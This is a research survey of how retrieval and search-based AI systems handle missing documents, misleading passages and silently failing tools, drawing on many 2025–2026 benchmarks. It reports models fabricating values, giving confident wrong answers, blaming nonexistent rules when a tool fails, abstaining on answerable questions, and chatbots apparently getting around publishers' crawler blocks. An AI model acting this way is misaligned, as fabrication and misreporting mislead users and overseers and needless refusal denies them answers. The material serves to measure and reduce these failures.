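The test poorly represents cases where a document is missing. The description of the patient or condition was still complete, so a doctor who knew the answer would say that it was not on the list, not that information was missing. A model could reasonably reject the new option because the question did contain enough information. The low rates therefore show more clearly that models tend to pick from the listed answers than that they fail to notice missing evidence.

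### One added sentence

Many of these results depend on what the developer tells the model to do. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* with three-part questions, such as whether a student's foreign degree qualifies, what English score the student needs and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference material covered only some parts, so a good reply would answer those and say that the material did not settle the rest.

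With no instruction about gaps, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts of questions that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0% for Haiku and 6% for Llama. A stronger model grading the same replies found somewhat more unsupported claims, but the rates still fell from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

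This small pilot, with 30 cases written by one person, suggests that the two models could recognize these gaps but did not treat them as a reason to stop until the prompt told them to. Kirichenko and colleagues also got models to abstain more often by using a system prompt, a standing instruction that described when not to answer.

Even with the added sentence, both models sometimes turned a cautious statement into a firm one. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and one reply turned this into an unqualified "no". By the stronger grader's count, 17% of Haiku's replies to covered parts and 19% of Llama's still contained an added or strengthened claim. Readers would find these claims hard to catch because the rest of the answer comes from the source.

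Models can also be too cautious and decline to answer when the passages contain enough information. In Mohammadi's test, Llama withheld an answer on 7% of the covered parts after the instruction. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of the questions whose passages held enough information, and GPT-5 abstained on 6.5%.

### Knowledge-gap canaries

Commercial products add their own search software and instructions, so a test of the model alone may not predict how they behave. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three such products with *knowledge-gap canaries*, questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the documents. A product that answers a canary must have used memory or guessed.

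The team took 1,000 short factual questions and collected one web document for each. A check then showed that 18 of the documents did not state the answer. The researchers kept those 18 questions as canaries instead of repairing the collection. They uploaded the same 1,000 documents to each product and asked every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per product.

A correct answer scored 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4, so a guess was worthwhile only above 80% confidence. Any answer to a canary also scored −4, even if it was correct. The last column below shows what each average score would have been if correct answers to canaries had earned the usual point.

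| Product | Canary trials answered, of 54 | Factually right | Average score | Score with credit for right canary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 0.862 | 0.872 |
| Gemini RAG | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 0.767 | 0.777 |

Across all 1,000 questions, the three products were 97% to 98% accurate when they answered. An ordinary accuracy score would have ranked Gemini first because it answered nearly every question. Gemini's results on the 18 canary questions clearly differed from those of the other two, but there were too few of these questions to rank OpenAI against CustomGPT.ai.

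CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, who released their logs so that others could check the results. The company's product did not rank first. It was the only one that never received the instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer, because of a limitation in how its platform accepts prompts. Gemini received that instruction and still answered 53 of 54 canary trials, so the near-perfect compliance in Mohammadi's pilot does not extend to every product.

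The logs suggest that the products followed different policies. In 89% of the cases where CustomGPT.ai declined an ordinary question, its search had returned no citations. Gemini's search attached passages to nearly every request, and Gemini answered. If an empty search result is the main cue to abstain, a search tool that always returns its top few passages removes that cue.

### Whether a correct memory answer is a failure

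The canary rule penalized 45 answers that were factually right. In defending the rule, do Rosario and colleagues argue that customers expect these products to answer from the customers' own documents or admit that the answer isn't there. A model's memory of public facts is often good enough to hide a violation. But the model has no correct memory of private contracts or medical records to draw on, so they expect answering from memory to produce fabrication in those cases. Their test used only public facts and did not check this prediction.

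In their counts, 45 of the 74 canary answers from the three products were right, or about 61%, compared with at least 97% of the products' answers to questions in general. A user who had learned to trust a product from its ordinary answers would therefore trust an answer from memory far too much, since nothing would show that it came from a different source. Mohammadi takes a similar position and counts an added claim as unsupported even when it is true, partly because rules on subjects like immigration can change after a model's training.

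Other researchers count a correct answer from memory as a success. Joren and colleagues say the ideal system answers correctly whenever the context and the model's memory together are enough. Forbidding answers from memory can make a system less useful than one with no documents. *MuninAI* (2026) describes two Qwen models that received the top five abstracts from a search of scientific papers. When the right paper was not among them, the models treated the abstracts as authoritative and declined to answer instead of trying from memory. Overall, both models scored lower with the abstracts than without them.

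Thakur and colleagues allow models to answer from memory but not to guess. One of their questions is whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. A model could infer that copper probably works like iron and be right, but they still want it to abstain because nothing in its training or in the passages establishes the answer. They found that a prompt restricting models to the context made them decline many questions that had answers in the wiki.

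The better rule depends on the question. An employee who asks how much notice the company must give wants to know what its contracts require, and a typical notice period from the model's memory wouldn't answer that. Someone who asks who sang a song usually just wants the singer's name, even if the assistant has a few web pages to work from. In both cases it helps to know where the answer came from. "The documents do not say, but from general knowledge it was probably Tami Lynn" gives the reader an answer and a reason to check it.

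Neither strict scoring rule has a category for an answer labeled as coming from memory. Mohammadi's rules count a hedged claim as a claim, and the canary score penalizes any attempted answer. Reporting labeled and unlabeled memory answers separately would show whether a system discloses when it answers from memory.

### Passages that support the wrong answer

All the gaps so far are ones that a careful reader could recognize. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared missing evidence with passages that seem to settle the question but support a wrong answer. His benchmark, GRAB-RAG, puts the same question to a model with four versions of a five-passage context:

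- *Supportive:* all five passages contain the answer.
- *Degraded:* three contain it, and two are related passages that do not.
- *Missing:* all five are related passages without the answer.
- *Misleading:* four lack the answer, and one is an originally correct passage in which the answer has become something else.

In one passage about a singer, for instance, the name Anne Archer replaced Tami Lynn, and the text still read naturally. Setiawan tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and told them to use only the context. When also told to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of questions in the missing version. In the misleading version, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

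He also tried other ways of making the models abstain. The figures below are averages over the three models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Instruction to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| The same, with reasoning about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
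| Abstain if the answer differs from the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Reasoning about whether the passage was sufficient helped little, because an altered passage does contain enough information for an answer. Comparing the answer with the one the model gave from memory caught more errors, but it also discarded many correct answers. The memory checks applied only when a model reported at least 50% confidence in its answer from memory.

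Setiawan counts every answer in the misleading version as a failure. This standard is demanding because an altered passage that reads naturally looks just like a genuine one. The models also had little outside knowledge to use, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without passages.

In a sample of 200 altered passages, 13% had a clumsy substitution that gave a clue, such as the wrong kind of name. The models abstained more often on HotpotQA (81.7%) than on simpler questions (52.4%). Setiawan suggests that changing one fact can break the chain of reasoning that HotpotQA questions require. He did not test large models, which may remember more of the facts.

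### When the overturning document is missing

GRAB-RAG uses a falsified passage, whereas the contract assistant read a genuine clause that a missing amendment had overridden. Few experiments remove only the overriding document and then examine the model's answer. The wrong-session test in *LayerRAG-Bench* is similar, but it replaced one document with another.

The closest experiment tested models that check other models' answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used 48 pairs of internet standards in which a newer document had replaced an older one. Each checking model saw an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the summaries that announced the replacement. In some runs the model also saw a line from an amendment record. For 24 of the pairs, the researchers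 had deleted the replacement from that record, so the line described the old standard as in force.

| Checking model | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone, of 24 | Caught with the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The models followed the record over evidence that most of them could use well when the record was absent. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. When warned that the record might omit replacements, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude identified most of the replaced standards that the record had led them to miss, but they also began again to report wrongly that older standards still in force had been replaced.

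The experiment only partly matches the case of the missing amendment, because the newer standard remained in view. A careful reader could have recognized the gap by inferring from the dates and summaries that the newer standard had replaced the older one. Still, the experiment shows how an incomplete source that looks authoritative can make models stop using other evidence.

Search can return a relevant passage but miss the one that contains the current answer. *Structure and Lineage Evidence for Vietnamese Statutory Article Retrieval on DRiLL* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example involving applications to a government scheme for rural industrial products. A 2014 circular requires one set of documents, but a 2018 amendment requires two sets and an electronic copy. The baseline search returned only the 2014 circular in all five runs, while a search that also used the links between laws found the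 amendment in four of five. A model given only the 2014 circular could reasonably answer that one set is enough.

A document that overturns an earlier one often uses different words, so a search for similar text can rank it very low. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a security flaw in a software package is still unpatched. The original report of the flaw matches the question closely. The release note announcing the fix mentions a "release" and a version number, and ranked 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. The system read the report and answered that the flaw was still unpatched.

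Such replacements are common in law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts later reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The team chose not to search case law directly, partly because the results might include overturned rulings. Instead, it included internal documents that alert lawyers to such rulings.

Counting how often models add "unless a later amendment changed it" would be more informative than testing whether they say "90 days" when they haven't been given the amendment, which would reveal little, as the example of the two companies showed. The count could also show whether models add such caveats more often for contracts, laws and software flaws than for facts that rarely change.

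## Search agents when the answer is not in the index

A model with a fixed set of passages can only answer or abstain, but a search agent whose search fails can reword the query, give up, or keep looking until something seems to fit.

Suppose the contract assistant can run its own searches and finds the letter that mentions "the notice period as amended". It would probably search for the amendment, but if nobody indexed the amendments folder, no search will find it. The best reply would then be that an amendment exists and the assistant could not find it. But the search tool returns its top few passages every time, and one might come from another supplier's amendment, which sets a 30-day period. While looking for an amendment, the assistant could easily mistake that one for the right one.

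### Search with the evidence removed

*BrowseComp-Plus* is a set of hard web-research questions with a fixed library of documents, labeled to show which ones support each answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) deleted all the supporting documents from the index, leaving irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. Six models answered the questions by searching this index and, separately, with no tools. Each model had four tries per question, and its score, called pass@4, is the share of questions it got right at least once.

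| Model | No tools | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with the search tool than without it. The researchers suggest that unhelpful results drew the agents away from correct answers they already had in memory and toward the hard negatives.

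But the grading model marked any reply without a definite answer as incorrect. An agent that searched, found nothing and said so would therefore score the same as one that gave a wrong name.

The instructions also differed. Without tools, the models were told to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. With search, most of the models were told to cross-check sources, avoid unsupported speculation, and answer once they had enough information. Agents that reached the step or text limit were asked for a final answer, but one based on what they had gathered. Pass@4 also rewards guessing, since one lucky guess in four attempts is enough.

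So although the agents lost about three-quarters of their correct answers, some of that fall could be proper caution, and the published scores do not show how much. For private contracts, which models rarely know from memory, the more important number would be how often the agents gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

### Queries that start from a guess

The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from search results. The share passed 60% in later rounds. After a failed search, agents often just reworded the previous query.

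When a search returned a supporting document, the agents often did not use it. A document counted as used if its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. GLM-5.1 used 24.7% of these documents, and DeepSeek v3.2 used 32.2%, the highest share among the four models.

Starting from a guess can be reasonable, since people also solve hard puzzles by thinking of a candidate and checking it. But a query built on a guess mostly finds documents about that guess. If the contract assistant guesses that the notice period is 60 days and searches for "60 days' notice", it will find the old clause and treat it as confirmation.

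To test agents when memory cannot help, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With live web search, 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp, an older set of web-research questions. Human searchers found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the old. This suggests that much of the agents' apparent search skill came from already knowing what to look for. The answers to the new questions were on the web, so the test did not measure how agents handle missing documents.

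### Searching instead of abstaining

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to search makes models less likely to abstain. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things nobody knows yet, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or lacked a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

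With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only slightly, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search. When the researchers raised o4-mini's limit from 0 to 19 rounds of search, its answer accuracy peaked at about seven searches, but its abstention rate kept falling.

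One of their comparisons comes close to a missing-document test. They replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a collection of web pages from which Wikipedia had been removed. The resources used per correct answer, measured in tokens and searches, rose to 3.6 times the original level. But accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and the models abstained about as often as before. They evidently got most of the same answers from memory or from other pages, so we can learn little from the comparison about what models do when they have no way to get the answer.

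Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also sorted the documents that searches returned for unanswerable questions. Some seemed to support an answer, while others indicated that there was none. The models abstained on 16% to 20% of questions when all the documents seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was none. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole difference. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. People write down what they know far more often than what they don't, and a company's index is even less likely to contain a note that its amendments folder is missing.

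Telling the models they were allowed to abstain raised the average abstention rate for six of them from 50.2% to 60.2%. Adding examples of good abstention raised it to 63.4%. Both changes lowered answer accuracy by less than two points. The gains are much smaller than in Mohammadi's pilot, where one added sentence removed nearly all unsupported claims, but that pilot used fixed passages and a different kind of question.

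### Refusing partway through a search

Many questions take several steps, and the problem may appear only after the agent has completed some of them. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 889 questions of two to five steps, each with one of the same three kinds of flaw. Ten models could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to eight times. They received no instructions about abstaining, and a refusal counted as correct only if it identified the actual flaw.

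The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, refused correctly on 42.9% of the questions. It was the only one that did better with search than without. Depending on the model, search overturned 20.4% to 67.3% of the correct refusals made without tools and turned only 4.2% to 16.9% of the other replies into correct refusals.

The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them, and almost never ran out of searches. Qwen3.6-27B answered only 26.1%, but on another 54.8% it used all eight searches without replying. Counting only wrong answers would make Qwen3.6-27B look far more careful than it was, since it correctly refused 16.2% of the questions, compared with 25.2% for GPT-5.4.

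If an agent stops without replying, the user cannot tell whether it found nothing or broke down. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of paired tasks in which an agent should act on one version and hold back on the other, therefore counts only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification as abstention. *HopRefusalBench*, though, allows eight searches, a tight limit for a five-step question, and did not ask agents that reached the limit for a final reply. If it had, some of those runs might have ended in a correct refusal and others in a wrong answer.

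When the models did refuse, they named the right flaw 84.7% to 98.4% of the time, depending on the model. They seem to have had more trouble deciding to refuse at all. Every model did better when the flaw was in the last step. When it came earlier, the later steps gave the agent something plausible to work on, and it often continued as though the earlier step had succeeded.

Correct refusal rates also varied with the kind of flaw in the question, from 17.1% to 59.0% for false premises, which a search can contradict, but only from 1.2% to 11.6% for questions that lacked a necessary detail. A missing document may be closer to a missing detail, since no search result will contradict the question.

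Neither benchmark tests that directly. Their questions have no answer in any index, while the question about the notice period is sound and has an answer in a folder that nobody indexed. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues chose their questions partly to keep search tool failures out of the results. Some questions also contain errors. In a manual check of *HopRefusalBench*, 80 of the 89 sampled questions passed.

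### Answering too early

An agent can also stop searching when it could still find useful evidence. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, introduced the benchmark SeekBench to measure this. They collected 28,493 runs on seven question sets, and a grading model judged at each step whether the search results were clear and held enough information to answer.

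The untrained agent, based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, answered without ever reaching such evidence in 63.1% of its runs. Worked examples in the prompt lowered this to 51.1%. The rate was 35.3% for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The trained agents also held back from answering after finding good evidence more often, in 8.5% of runs compared with 3.0% for the untrained agent.

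Agents that answered early were usually wrong. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they had good evidence and 8.4% when they had none. Shao and colleagues had removed questions that the agents could answer without searching, so memory helped less than it would in ordinary use. Agents recovered fastest when they refined a query or followed up on a result, while repeating a query hardly helped.

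Some early answers look complete because the agent has checked part of the question. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, call this *illusory completion*. They used 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three separate conditions. For each candidate answer, a grading model recorded which conditions the search results supported and which the agent believed were met.

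In their illustration, an agent considers Drake, Justin Bieber and The Weeknd, and chooses Drake. The search results support the first condition, but the agent asserts the second without evidence, overlooks a result that disproves the third, and never checks the fourth. Other agents repeat searches that find nothing new, then answer anyway.

The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, got 56.7% of the questions right, but on 52.1% it gave an answer with at least one condition unsupported or disproved. The two groups overlap because 19.1% of its answers were correct but not fully supported. An agent may have known from memory that some of the unsupported conditions were met, but the grading did not count that as support.

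Ko and colleagues then showed agents a running record of which conditions the search results had confirmed, disproved or left open. For one agent built on gpt-oss-120b, the share of questions with inadequately supported answers fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing the same agent to keep searching lowered the share of inadequately supported answers almost as far, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3% and took about 27 more turns. Tongyi DeepResearch barely changed, going from 52.1% to 51.4%.

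Such a record can show a recognizable gap by listing a condition as still open. It would not have helped with the original contract question, because that question has only one condition and the old clause appears to meet it.

Agents that work through files fail in similar ways. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on updating software manuals after a change in the code or a report that something was missing. In an audit of 1,267 submissions, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions in 33.1% of cases. In 30.1%, it edited the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages out of date. The agents had access to the whole repository, so these failures came from how they searched. Outright fabrication was much less common, at 6.1%.

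### AI search products

With deployed products, the public usually cannot see what the search tools retrieved. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports a test of eight such tools, done from the outside by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article among its first three results.

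Columbia Journalism Review found that AI search tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, but it signaled doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Paid chatbots gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones.

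Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, so a tool might have had no lawful way to reach the article, or at least none the publisher had agreed to. Blocking would explain a failure to find the article but not a made-up answer. Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini, given 100 queries about articles from publishers that blocked it, declined 25 and got 73 partly or entirely wrong. Copilot, the tool that declined most, was not blocked from any of the articles, probably because it shares its crawler with the Bing search engine. Its refusals therefore had some other cause, such as its instructions or training.

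A publisher's block also doesn't reliably show what a tool has read. Several of the chatbots seemed to get around the publishers' robots.txt files, and some cited copies of articles on other sites. When a tool answered wrongly, it may never have found the article, or it may have found a copy and misattributed it, and the test could not always show which.

The Tow Center had seen the same pattern in an earlier test of ChatGPT alone. ChatGPT gave 153 partly or entirely wrong answers and only seven times acknowledged that it might be unable to answer. Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that Google and Bing usually respond to an exact quotation with either the matching words in bold or a message that there are no results, a signal that ChatGPT's users did not have.

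These figures describe products from early 2025, and the center has not repeated the eight-tool test in its later work. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead discusses breaking news. It cites a test by *Wired* after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, in which some AI platforms gave wildly inaccurate answers. One reply was "That didn't happen". Qwen3 32B made the same mistake about copper horse armor, but in this case the missing evidence had been widely reported.

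## Tools, files and images that fail without an error message

Besides searching, an agent can call tools that look up an account, query a database or open a file. Any of these can fail, and the agent's next step depends heavily on whether the tool's output indicates the failure.

Suppose the contract assistant has a tool that looks up the current notice period for any agreement. If something goes wrong, the tool might return either of these replies:

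```
{"status": "error", "code": 504, "message": "Request timed out"}

{"status": "ok", "data": {"notice_period": null}}
```

The timeout is a *signaled failure* because the reply includes an error message. The null value is an *unsignaled failure* because the reply has the same "ok" status as a successful one but contains no notice period. In both cases the honest answer is that the lookup failed. The null value is recognizable as a gap, but a reply of 60 when the right value was 90 would not be.

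### Eight kinds of unusable reply

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what models do after each kind of failure. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional business systems, such as a bank and a warehouse. Each question asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model had to call the tool, which always returned something unusable, and retrying produced the same reply.

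A grading model then gave each response one of four labels:

- *Honest report:* gives no value and explains that the tool's reply was unusable.
- *Unfaithful refusal:* gives no value but blames a rule or limit that does not exist, such as having no access to account balances.
- *Hedged:* gives a value and warns that it may be wrong.
- *Fabrication:* gives a value without a warning.

The researchers count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The main results cover the 688 questions about information the tool was described as providing. On the other 336, a model could truthfully say that the tool did not offer the information, and the grader had trouble judging such refusals.

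| What the tool returned | Status in the reply | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| The word "REDACTED" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information, or a value marked unavailable | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the field the question needed | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
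| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

Overall, 14.10% of the responses were dishonest, and nearly all of those were fabrications. Hedging occurred once in the study's 5,111 responses.

The highest figures probably overstate the danger to a human reader. If the tool returns "#Zx!!" as the balance and the model repeats it, Sethi and colleagues count this as fabrication, just as if the model had made up a balance of $4,182.30. But the model has invented nothing, and the user can see that something is wrong, whereas an outdated balance is more likely to fool someone. The published rates combine repeated and invented values, and the two highest are for cases where the tool returned meaningless text in place of the value.

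The prompt mattered less than the status. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, 10.17% of responses were still dishonest. The researchers also read the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents, and none included instructions for when a tool fails. With the prompt from one of them, CrewAI, 24.67% of responses were dishonest, though that test used a simpler procedure and a different mix of questions.

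Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were tested on only some of the prompts. In all three, adding the instruction to rely on the tool's value raised the fabrication rate by 6 to 17 percentage points.

### A status line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt. Before answering, the model had to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and it had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 of 688 (0.87%).

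Telling the model to verify the tool's reply helped less. The rate was 4.51% when this instruction replaced the one to rely on the tool, and 6.54% when the prompt contained both. Sethi and colleagues conclude that a model needs a named alternative to answering. They may be right, but the instruction that named one also listed examples of failure, including null values, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. These examples closely match the failures in the benchmark, so they may account for part of the improvement.

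The same instruction also worked in other developers' prompts, though less completely. It lowered the rate from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt on half of the business systems, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with the prompt from smolagents, another framework.

A program can read the model's status line and stop a failed lookup before it reaches anyone. When the model wrote FAILED, the rest of its response was honest more than 99% of the time. It fabricated an answer in nearly half of the responses that left out the status line, so a missing line is also a warning.

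But every tool call in the benchmark failed. A model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, so the results do not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value. A developer would need to test that on working tools before relying on the instruction.

### Zero rows from a live service

Real services often fail without an error message. The people-search service, for example, returned nobody when the query used "vice_president" instead of "vp". Li and colleagues also tested what agents tell users after such a failure. They ran 192 complete conversations with models from several companies. Of these, 94 ended with a reply of zero rows, although the agents had asked about groups such as engineers at US companies, of whom there are millions.

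In one run, a DeepSeek model was looking for information security staff. The service it used can filter people by department, but its description gives only one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive". The model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", and got zero rows each time. The term it needed was "it", for information technology. Its guesses were sensible, but trying more synonyms for "security" would never have produced that term.

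Another model tried "engineering" twice and then removed the filter, which returned 42,619,384 people from every department. If it had reported that number as the count of engineers, the answer would have looked more believable than zero but still been wrong.

Models tried another value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those runs recovered. In 41% of runs, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without a hedge. One answer was "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." In about another 12%, the model invented a figure, such as 120,000 people working in human resources. A single model produced eight of these roughly eleven figures, so the 12% is weak evidence about models in general.

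Most answers included some caution, and one suggested that the department filter might need a different value. That suggestion was honest, but the user never saw the query and was less able than the model to fix it.

In the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, an empty reply led to dishonest responses only 8.1% of the time. The kind of question probably explains much of the difference. An empty reply obviously doesn't give a bank balance, but zero rows can easily look like an answer to "How many?"

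Li and colleagues repaired this service by listing the accepted terms in its *schema*, the machine-readable description of what a tool accepts. The models chose an unaccepted department in all 88 attempts with the original description and in none of the 89 attempts with the list.

A list of allowed values also lets software reject a bad value with an error that names the valid ones, instead of failing silently. Across 27 providers, bad values produced an error in all 111 cases where the schema contained a rule that software could check. Where the rule appeared only in a written description, 44 of 61 failed silently. Nearly all of the 111 errors came from the intermediary Monid, which checked requests before passing them on, so they show the value of checking more than the quality of the providers. In a separate collection of 2,501 public API descriptions, only 15.2% of the parameters had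 a rule that software could check.

A tool call can also fail while returning a full page of results. One car-sales service described its condition filter as "used or new", although it also accepted "cpo" for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts, and the service returned plausible listings for the wrong kind of car. Li and colleagues call this a *semantic downgrade*. Their automatic checks could not detect it because the query and its results were valid, and the error was visible only by comparison with the original request.

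### Half the rows and a confident total

Sethi and colleagues found that replies cut off before the value did little harm. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that partial data was the worst of the nine faults they tested. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server, and made one tool call go wrong in each run.

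Over 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time and said the data was unavailable or gave no result 37.1% of the time. In the remaining 17.3%, they stated something wrong or unsupported as fact, which Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. The fabrication rate was 38.3% in the 324 partial-data runs, and by the paper's figures these runs produced about a third of all fabricated answers. That rate may understate the problem, because in at least 84 of these runs the fault left the tool's reply unchanged.

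In one case, an agent had to add up the revenue in a file. The tool returned only half the rows, and the agent reported a total of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

This example shows why the two studies have different findings on cut-off replies. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value and cut the reply off before it, so the model had nothing to report. Kaynar and colleagues often asked for a total or an average, which an agent can calculate from any number of rows, and the result looks like one calculated from the full file. Similarly, the biology agent received 1,000 of 10,000 records and described them as complete.

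The studies also use "fabrication" differently. Kaynar and colleagues compared each final answer with the truth, so a correct sum of incomplete rows counts as fabricated even though the agent invented no numbers. A company that relies on the total is harmed just as much as if the agent had invented it, but telling the agent not to make things up will not prevent this error.

In these runs, the agent accepts faulty data as soon as it arrives and builds its answer on it, which Kaynar and colleagues call *silent ingestion*. In 554 of the 609 runs where the tool returned partial or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. Repeating the call would have returned the same faulty data, but the agent had no evidence of that, and it would probably have tried again if it had detected a possible fault.

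A more direct test kept the task and the failing call the same and changed only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. The rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with the message for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, so a small model may need more than a clear error message.

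The 16.0% also qualifies the finding by Sethi and colleagues that no response was dishonest after an error. Their model had one tool and no other way to get the value. Kaynar and colleagues designed every task so that the agent could work around the fault, for example by finding the data elsewhere. An agent that tries this can end up with a wrong answer.

The remedies tested helped least with partial data. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate for partial data rose from 38% to 40%. Adding a second, stronger model to watch for errors and check final answers against the tool results lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate for partial data fell only to 32.1%. This monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 partial-data runs, because no error had appeared and the numbers matched the rows the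 agent had received.

Software would need information missing from the reply to detect that half of a file is missing, such as how many rows the file should have.

### Loud and quiet faults

A wrong final answer does not show whether the agent missed the fault or noticed it and failed to recover. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured noticing and recovery separately. It ran six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems for jobs such as trading and booking travel, for 1,920 trials. Three faults were "loud", with an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. One was "quiet", with the tool returning a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

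A grading model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The grader was not told whether there had been a fault. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% of trials with a quiet one.

The agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had worked properly, so some of the apparent detections in the 58.8% were probably chance. But nobody could have caught every silent fault. An agent can tell that a fuel reading is wrong if it exceeds the size of the tank, but not if it is 20% too low.

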